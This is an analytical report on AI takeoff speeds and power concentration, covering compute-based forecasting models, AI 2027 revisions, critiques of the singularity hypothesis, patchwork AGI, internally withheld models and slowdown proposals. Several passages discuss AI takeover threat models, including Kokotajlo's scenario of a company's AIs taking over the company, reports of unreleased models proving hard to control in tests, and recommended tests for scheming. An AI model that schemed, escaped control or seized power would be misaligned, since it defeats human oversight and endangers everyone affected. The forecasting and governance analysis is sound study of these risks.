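AI agents have also improved fairly steadily at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real projects and measures the share they complete at least as well as a professional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. In between, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 4.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Claude Fable 5 then roughly doubled the score again to reach 16.1%.

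### The search for a by-product jump

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. This looks like a jump, and on OpenAI's launch page Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's performance a step-like improvement. But MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, points out that OpenAI compared Astra's score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. Astra's set-up preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI also wanted its models to handle unfamiliar tasks, so even a real jump here wouldn't be a by-product of other work.

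Robotics is a better candidate for a jump. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the improvement extends to robotics tasks on which it had never explicitly trained the model.

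That wording leaves open whether Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on other robotics tasks. It had improved the model's vision, which a robot controller needs. Strict scoring could also exaggerate the change. If a typical task has five steps that must all go right, raising the success rate per step from 77% to 92% would raise the score from 27% to 66%.

Even if robot control was entirely a by-product, it was one new skill in a model that Anthropic had built to be general. Under the side-effect argument, a general system would emerge suddenly from narrow work. Today's general models instead followed a long series of weaker general models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, which people built, used and improved, much as Christiano expected. This history is weaker evidence about Byrnes's scenario, because a different kind of AI wouldn't affect these trends until it started to work.

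## Takeoff models under different assumptions about developers' aims

Forecasters can't tell from past trends how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself, so they build models. Most of these models treat takeoff as a distance that developers cover at some speed, and developers' aims can change both the distance and the speed.

### The basic calculation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured the distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For the largest training run at any given time,

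C = S × H × M

where C is effective compute, S is the quality of the software, H is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and M is the number of dollars spent on the run. If S doubles, each unit of computing power achieves twice as much. The growth rates of the three quantities add up:

g(C) = g(S) + g(H) + g(M)

where g is the growth rate of whatever is in the brackets. Suppose AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs G factors of ten more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of them, and C grows by v factors of ten a year. Takeoff then lasts about

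T = G / v

years. Developers' aims could enter this calculation in four places:

- **Investment.** Developers who want AGI may raise M before customers pay for it.
- **The research share.** Chips that serve customers can't run experiments, so a company that diverts chips to research improves S faster.
- **The gap.** G is the remaining distance between partial and full automation. If developers neglect general systems while chips and algorithms improve, they may have crossed much of it without knowing.
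- **Returns to research.** This is how much S improves for a given amount of work. Developers can choose what to study, but they can't choose how hard the next discovery will be.

### Davidson's model

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, provided that firms could adopt it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess for G was 4, with a plausible range of about 1 to 8. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives a G of about 5. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence gave about 2.

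If people did all the research, C would grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year while developers could still move more of the world's chips to the largest training run, and by about 0.4 a year after that. At an average of 0.5 a year, C would take eight years to grow by four factors of ten.

Partial automation shortens this. Suppose AI does a fraction *x* of research tasks. People can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). Running a huge number of AIs raises it further, up to

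1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Davidson guessed −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all research tasks would then speed up research by a factor of between two and eight.

With this feedback, his best-guess settings gave a takeoff of about five years. When he ran the model many times with uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, gives a median of 3.6 years.

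Davidson's model doesn't require anyone to want AGI. Investment speeds up when people "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumed would happen once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. He set the later growth rates by judgement and didn't derive them from profits or goals. He also allowed that AGI could be many narrow AIs working together, and wrote in a footnote that his model fits this reading better than it fits a single general system.

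In Davidson's takeoff model, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. If developers divided the same computing power equally among 100 specialist systems, the largest run would be 100 times smaller. So although Davidson's definition of AGI suits the services view, much of the speed in his model comes from developers concentrating their chips on one system, as they would if they were pursuing AGI directly.

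The original dates from Davidson's model are now largely outdated. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updated inputs move the prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth, and investment responds to conditions inside the model. In such a model, developers will build more capable AI as long as automation is profitable, whether or not they want AGI. *GATE* is mainly a tool for exploring scenarios, so it has no single main result, but the AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 under its median settings.

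### Whether software progress can speed itself up

Both models are mainly about the road to full automation. What happens afterwards depends heavily on a number that Daniel Eth and Davidson used in 2025 in work for Forethought, a research organisation. The number, *r*, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In symbols,

S = *a*R^*r*

where R is all the research effort so far and *a* is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so

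dR/dt = *kf*S

where dR/dt is research effort per year, *f* is the share of computing power that goes to research, and *k* is a constant that converts computing power into research. It follows that each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is above 1, software progress speeds itself up, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months, which is an invented figure.

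| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

Davidson's 2023 estimate for software was 1.25, based on data he called shaky. A developer's aims affect *f*. If a company halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, every time in the last column doubles, but the middle column stays the same. A company that cares mostly about current sales could therefore delay an acceleration without preventing it.

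Experiments complicate this because they need chips as well as researchers. Suppose doubling the number of automated researchers raises useful research effort by only 62%, a factor of about 2^0.7, because the researchers have to wait for the same chips. The condition for acceleration then becomes 0.7*r* > 1, which an *r* of 1.25 does not meet.

In later Forethought work from August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large a software-driven acceleration would be. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Their analysis begins when AI can do all AI research, so it doesn't depend on how developers reached that point, though it assumes that somebody then uses the AI for research.

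Davidson and Houlden express improvements as additional parallel workers. On a related point, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises standard models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). Making a coding service cheaper improves efficiency, but a million copies of it may still be unable to choose a good research direction.

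### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) made the takeoff estimates for *AI 2027* in *Takeoff Forecast*. They guessed how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The first date below is an assumption from the scenario, and the others are medians.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Date |
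|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The speed-up grows on the way to each milestone. If it rises from *m* to *n* by a steady percentage for each unit of progress, then Y years of human work take

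Y × (1/*m* − 1/*n*) / ln(*n*/*m*)

calendar years. For the 19-year step, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or about 0.3 years, close to the four months in the table.

This forecast depends more on direct pursuit than the others do. It follows a leading "AGI project" that uses AI for AI research as soon as it can. Running the AI coders wouldn't take much computing power from other uses, because by definition 5% of the company's computing budget would be enough to run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers. Experiments would need far more computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that coding might become about 100 times faster while research as a whole sped up only fivefold, partly because researchers would still have to wait for results.

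In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with one in which takeoff was typically slower. In the new model, the fastest takeoffs come from improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Under the old model's median settings, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Under the new median settings, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer, and successive doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. Those medians are close to what the simple equations give for *r* = 2 and *r* = 0.8, although the models differ. The group also moved its estimated date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because its earlier timelines model had neglected diminishing returns and the need for experiments.

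The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the model to account for the time needed to train new models with better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also made the assumption about developers explicit by stating that their forecasts now describe what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. That is a stronger condition than developers wanting AGI, because it also excludes government intervention and voluntary delays.

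The August update put AI progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

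In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants developers to pause. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier argument that weaker general systems would come first, but it means they may not come much earlier.

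METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date but a similar direction, using eight parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It doesn't require fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. METR made this estimate in February, before its report on Anthropic.

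A takeoff forecast that shifts by years within twelve months isn't precise enough to distinguish between developers' aims. Assuming that a company wants coding revenue rather than AGI could easily change the forecast less than switching to another version of the same forecasting model.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, questions whether an explosion would continue for long. His target is the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

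1. Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than 40 new approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
3. One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. As in Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of the steps makes it at most ten times faster.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
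5. Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have led to roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Thorstad also finds the opposing arguments too weak to overcome these doubts. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent systems, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom suggested that the first computer copy of a human brain could improve quickly. Thorstad agrees, but sees no reason to think the improvement would last.

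The second reason is less damaging than it looks, because models that use *r* already include diminishing returns. In Thorstad's example, Moore's law, hardware capacity doubled about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, so keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much effort. Just over four doublings of effort therefore produced about 21 doublings of capacity. If cumulative effort grew at the same rate as annual effort, *r* was about 5, close to Davidson's estimate for hardware. If chips could do all chip research and improvements took effect immediately, an *r* of 5 would be more than enough for progress to accelerate, even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

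A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper makes a general version of this reply, arguing that standard growth models predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can replace most workers and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Another comment defends the paper on the grounds that economic growth differs from growth in intelligence, and that the paper never treated diminishing returns as decisive.

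Thorstad and Davidson's disagreement about bottlenecks is mainly about ρ, which measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. With 90% of tasks automated, Davidson's formula allows a speed-up of between 10 and 1,000 times. Thorstad's limit of ten is the extreme case, in which extra work can't make up for a shortage at all. That is right for the steps of a fixed algorithm, but research is more flexible. Another commenter on Harris's summary points out that developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more.

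The fifth reason is harder to dismiss. The August version of the AI Futures Project's model assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so steady exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress on the index. Progress speeds up only if effective compute grows faster than exponentially, which requires *r* to stay high enough as the easy discoveries run out.

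Thorstad's argument is strongest against very long explosions. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. That could include the step from 20% to 100% automation, which was Davidson's main concern, and even a year or two of rapid progress afterwards. The argument applies whatever developers want, because Thorstad attributes the difficulty to the research problem rather than to whoever is working on it.

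### Takeoff length in four cases

An example with invented numbers shows how much developers' choices could matter. Suppose four factors of ten separate AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them.

| Case | Gap still to cross | Growth per year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pursuit | 4 factors | 1 factor | 4 years |
| Services first | 4 factors | 0.5 factors | 8 years |
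| Unplanned by-product | 1 factor | 1 factor | 1 year |
| Agreed restraint | 3.2 factors after a two-year pause | 1 factor | 3.2 years, or 5.2 with the pause |

The services case is slower because developers divide their computing power among many systems. In the by-product case, chips and algorithms have improved while developers neglected general systems, much as in the earlier toy example of a jump. When somebody trains a general system, the resulting overhang already covers three factors, so only one remains.

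Suppose developers pause the training of more capable models for two years while the available hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. That growth is log₁₀(2.5), or about 0.4 factors of ten a year, which adds up to about 0.8 over the pause. If developers can use all the added hardware as soon as the pause ends, full automation is delayed by only 1.2 years. If algorithms also double in efficiency each year, they add another 0.6 factors of ten, and the delay falls to 0.6 years. A pause that also stopped the growth of hardware and research would cause the full two-year delay.

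These growth rates leave out the speed-up from automated research. Suppose growth becomes four times as fast once developers have crossed half the gap. Direct pursuit then takes two years for the first half and six months for the second, while services take four years and then one. The services case still takes twice as long, but developers cross the second half of the gap in one year instead of the four implied by the eight-year figure.

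### The order in which abilities arrive

#### Direct pursuit

Developers build systems that do many things badly and then improve them. These systems are likely to become very good at coding early, because code is easy to test. In the AI Futures Project's model, they develop research taste next, and then superhuman ability in nearly everything else.

Most of the economy could adopt AI more slowly than AI's abilities grow. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that AI might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, while its actual use might take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95%, if people keep AI under control. AI research would be an exception, since the companies that build AI can use it in their own research immediately.

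#### Services first

Separate systems become superhuman at one task after another, starting with tasks that have plenty of data and paying customers. A service might translate far better than any person before any service can run a hospital department. Drexler's development services then build services for the remaining tasks, and the collection becomes general before any single system does. AI research is automated in pieces, with the choice of research questions probably among the last, and a general agent comes after that, if anyone builds one.

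This order could make AGI arrive sooner even though takeoff lasts longer. Davidson found that, if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. In a longer takeoff, AI that is good enough to help with research arrives longer before AGI, so it has more time to speed up the remaining work. Specialised research tools might speed up that work in the same way.

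#### Unplanned by-product

Narrow systems keep improving for years, but each can do little outside its own field. A general system then overtakes many of them at nearly the same time. AI research becomes automatable at about the same time as accounting and law, so there is little or no period in which AI speeds up research while people still direct it.

Further progress could be very fast, because there would already be enough chips to run many copies of the new system. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He suspects that if AGI comes late, takeoff will be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated and the first methods to work will use it inefficiently. Davidson can represent some kinds of jump in his equations with a small value of G, but not all, so he adjusted his final estimates by hand.

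#### Agreed restraint

Whether AI spreads through the economy before it becomes more capable depends on what developers or governments agree to stop. If they limit the training of stronger models but let people keep using existing ones, AI spreads while its highest abilities stay roughly constant. Hospitals and schools would have time to adopt it before AI researchers got a better version, whereas if developers pursued AGI directly, the researchers would get the better version first.

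The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a slowdown. According to a commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the scenario keeps AI at about the level of top human experts, and efforts such as curing diseases and reversing ageing begin to succeed in the late 2030s. An agreement might instead restrict general models and exempt specialised ones, which would give developers a reason to build services first, whatever they had wanted before.

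### What stays the same when the aims change

Drexler's point that services could produce an intelligence explosion fits the later models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI enlarges the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI. A collection of bounded services could drive this loop whether or not the companies involved were trying to build AGI.

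The explosion might happen across several companies rather than inside one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio of the first to the second is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades with each round of development. Improvements that companies share can push the ratio above 1 for the industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose an improvement at any one of three companies leads to further improvements worth 0.6 of the original there and 0.3 at each of the other two. Each company's own ratio is 0.6, but the total is 1.2, so progress across the three amplifies itself. Companies that sell each other research tools could be in this position without any of them planning it.

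Gradual progress can also be fast in any of the four cases. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even without a discontinuity. So evidence that developers are pursuing generality directly and building weaker general systems along the way is a reason to expect fewer jumps, but only a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff.

The same limits apply in each case. Researchers need chips for experiments and data for training, and discoveries may get harder faster than AI gets better at making them. Nobody has measured this balance well, and knowing every developer's exact aims wouldn't reveal it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

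## Who holds power and how much warning there is in each case

The length of a takeoff doesn't determine who ends up in control. A four-year takeoff gives governments a fair chance to prepare if a dozen companies sell similar systems that anyone can test, but the time helps much less if one company keeps its best system to itself. Forecasters worry most that somebody will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let them impose their will on everyone else.

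No developer seems to have a large lead yet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He knows how strong Anthropic's unreleased models are but has to guess about everyone else's, so the true gaps could be larger.

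### Services first

If developers build services first, many companies could be near the front, each ahead in a few fields. Drexler thinks this removes some of the fear around superintelligence. Bostrom had written about "superpowers", such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one actor far outperforms the rest of the world combined, so only one actor can have a given superpower at a time. If 50 companies each have a superhuman hacking service, their abilities would astonish people today, but none of them has a superpower. Drexler accepts that automated AI research could still open a large gap between the first company and the second.

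He also expects people to have time to prepare, because very capable services can arrive before AGI agents do. They could use that time to build defences, in roughly this order:

1. Some services invent attacks and others design defences, in simulations that make the physics easier for the attackers.
2. People install the defences that survive, with far more resources than the simulations called for.
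3. Surveillance systems estimate the most that any untrustworthy actor could physically do.
4. Security systems stay strong enough to block it.

An agent that appeared after all this could be superintelligent and hostile and still be unable to take over. The plan doesn't require anyone to have worked out how to give agents good goals. But whoever ran the surveillance and security systems might have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Drexler wants these systems to be impartial, and says this raises questions about law and government that he doesn't try to answer.

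#### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler, doubted there would be time to prepare. Once services were good enough, somebody could connect them to make an AGI agent or use them to design one, so agents would arrive at nearly the same time as the services meant to defend against them.

Shah suggested that Drexler would say an agent couldn't do much that the services couldn't, so building one quickly wouldn't let anyone take over the world. Wei Dai replied that in that case nobody would need special defences against agents, because ordinary police and armies with access to the same services would be enough. Since Drexler describes special defences at length, Wei Dai reasoned, he must expect a delay. Wei Dai's best guess was that Drexler thought an AGI agent needed conceptual breakthroughs and services didn't.

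Shah's own reason for a delay was that existing training methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and nobody knew how to train one to pursue a goal over many years. Wei Dai replied that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. Shah thought this would differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and people could still read the plans before approving them. But somebody in a hurry might approve the plans without reading them.

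Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler was relying on senior decision-makers to restrict access to the most powerful planning services. That works only if fairly responsible organisations develop those services well before anyone else can. McCluskey found this plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

Wei Dai has the stronger case now that language models exist, because companies already sell general agents while most of the defences Drexler described are still ideas. People can still prepare, but they will have to do so while agents improve. The agents on sale can't yet rebuild themselves without human help, so there may still be some time before the most dangerous kind arrives.

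#### General ability from a network of agents

People would build Drexler's collection of services deliberately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how a similar collection could become general without anyone planning it, and calls the result "patchwork AGI". Its example is a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a fourth hands out the work and combines the results. If enough agents could find and hire each other in this way, the network might be able to do nearly everything a person can.

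Outsiders could easily miss this, because developers and governments mostly test one model at a time, and every agent in the network could appear limited when tested alone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the network itself. A monitor could track the hardest tasks that teams of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming stable groups that exchange a lot of information. Even with this monitoring, there might be no clear moment when AGI arrives.

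Patchwork AGI could also arrive suddenly. If thousands of capable agents already exist but work together badly, a better program for dividing up the work could quickly make the whole network much more capable. This is another overhang, in which the unused resource is cooperation between agents rather than chips. Its size depends on how hard it is to connect agents, and standard protocols are making that easier.

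*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still find it hard to get them to cooperate. When they train agents as a team, the agents tend to settle into working separately instead of dividing the job. The paper's model also allows for AI that beats every human at individual tasks but coordinates too poorly for teams to show increasing returns. If real agents stay in that condition for a while, a network of specialists will take longer to become general than its members' abilities suggest.

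Nobody would own all of a patchwork AGI, but some companies could still have a lot of power over it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may coordinate more easily if they are copies of one underlying model. The company that supplied that model could affect most of the network at once by changing or withdrawing it. A network of copies may also be less capable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers groups of AGI agents as a route to superintelligence, argues that human organisations get much of their collective intelligence from members who specialise in different things.

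### Direct pursuit

When developers pursue AGI directly, few can afford to stay near the front, but outsiders get plenty of warning as long as the developers sell each model they build. Customers and independent testers can watch general models improve for years. However, they may get used to steady progress, since no single step is alarming in the way a sudden jump would be.

#### Kokotajlo on decisive strategic advantage

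It would be natural to expect a gradual takeoff to keep power spread out, because the second-best project is never far behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one actor could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years has plausibly been enough to dominate the world.
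2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.
4. A company could keep such a lead for a few years, because spies and departing employees wouldn't leak its secrets much faster than they do now.

In the same review, he withdrew the fourth step because he realised he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

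Some invented numbers make the mistake clearer. Suppose everyone discovers ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. Suppose it needs 300 secret ideas, or a 30-year lead, to dominate the world. If progress then becomes ten times faster, everyone discovers 100 ideas a year, and the lead needed shrinks to three years. But the leader's own lead also shrinks, to less than four months, because it still has only 30 of the 300 ideas it needs.

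The result changes if the leader's progress comes mostly from its own secrets. If every company keeps all its ideas secret, the second company accelerates just as the first did, but three years later, so the leader stays three years ahead. If 90% of new ideas are public, all the companies speed up together and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that distributed progress makes a decisive advantage less likely. He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company that advantage.

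Christiano had a different objection. An AI company needs to trade with the rest of the economy for chips, energy and data. He expected a company that sold its innovations to grow much faster than one that only used them in-house. Wei Dai pointed out that a company can sell the output of its innovations while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers do this when they sell access to a model without publishing its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to copy it.

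Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using better technology to lobby and manoeuvre its way into control of the American government rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs had taken over the company.

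Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by six to 12 months, which is within the range that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive in a very fast takeoff. By Kokotajlo's later reasoning, though, that lead should shrink as progress speeds up, unless a growing share of the progress is private.

#### Keeping the strongest models internal

Automating AI research may lead companies to keep their progress private. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. Skilled AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more in-house than on sale. Using it also helps the company build the next model, so the leading company can extend its lead. Stix and colleagues think companies may increasingly limit what they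 release, and may only ever use some systems internally.

This makes Kokotajlo's original argument more plausible, because the leader's best research tools are no longer available to anyone else. It also removes much of the warning that direct pursuit normally gives. Scores on a benchmark such as the Epoch Capabilities Index could rise smoothly for a year while the strongest internal model became far more capable than any model on the chart.

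Some of this has already happened. Axios reported in late 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models than the public could use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which says that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. When an Anthropic mathematician used one such model, an unreleased version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders could infer that it was remarkable at mathematics, but not how good it was at hacking or AI research.

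Companies seem to be holding these models back mainly for safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some of Axios' sources described tests in which the models were difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Withholding a model out of caution also affects the balance of power in much the same way as withholding it to beat a rival, if the company keeps using it for research.

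The need for revenue limits how far a company can go in withholding its new models. Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay for enormous amounts of computing power, and customers will eventually leave a company that sells only old models while its competitors sell new ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies would offer their strongest systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of releasing their full capabilities. Companies would still earn revenue, and outsiders would learn a little more about what the systems can do.

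Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected government agencies a description of each system and its test results before using it internally. They also recommend a board at each company to oversee internal use, and tests for scheming, which is when an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Rules like these would let a government know what the most advanced systems can do even when the public couldn't, though rival companies and other countries would still have to guess.

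### An unplanned by-product

Warning is shortest when general ability arrives as a by-product, because the usual signs are missing. No weak general systems are on sale for anyone to test, scores on narrow tasks rise at their normal pace, and no company announces a goal or a date. Nobody writes safety rules for such a system because nobody is trying to build one, and the developer may be as surprised as everyone else.

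The chip overhang also leaves little time after the first system appears. In the earlier example of takeoff lengths, the by-product case took only a year, and a legislature could spend that whole year debating whether the reports were true.

The number of actors who would hold the technology is harder to predict. If the ability appeared in a laboratory and the owner recognised it, one company would have it, possibly a small one that no government was watching, as in Byrnes's scenario. If it appeared in an ordinary product update, thousands of customers would get it on the same day. Either way, the first group's lead might not last. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Copying a training method could take much less time than building a nuclear industry, especially for companies that already had the chips. But a lead of a few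 months might be decisive if progress after the jump were very fast.

A pure version of this case is unlikely now that general language models are public and thousands of people test for general ability. The closest modern equivalent would be a patchwork AGI that came together suddenly. Its parts would all be on sale, but people would have little warning about what the parts could do together.

### Agreed restraint

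In the other three cases, nobody chooses how much warning there will be. Proposals for restraint are meant to create more warning. Some would stop the pursuit of AGI, and others would only slow it down.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop developers from building AGI, which he defines as AI with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that AI with all three properties would be uncontrollable. He proposes that governments put hard limits on the computing power anyone could use to train or run an AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the limits through them, partly with security features built into the chips. Developers of AI that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm it caused. They could still build "Tool AI", which might be extremely capable but would lack at least one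 of the properties. Aguirre would allow more powerful AI later, once humanity knew how to build it safely and had deliberately decided to do so.

The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. It doesn't ask anyone to change the pace yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and Pachocki's, according to Willison (2026).

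Amodei's November plan would change both who holds power and how much warning there is. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and independent testers would examine it. The government could block unsafe models. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to develop a stronger one. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Five months earlier, Anthropic had called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The two positions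 are compatible if Amodei objects mainly to a pause that leaves some countries out. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, criticizes him for not saying whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

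Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill goes further than anything the companies have suggested, but it hasn't become law.

| Proposal | Main measure | Effect on the pursuit of AGI |
|---|---|---|
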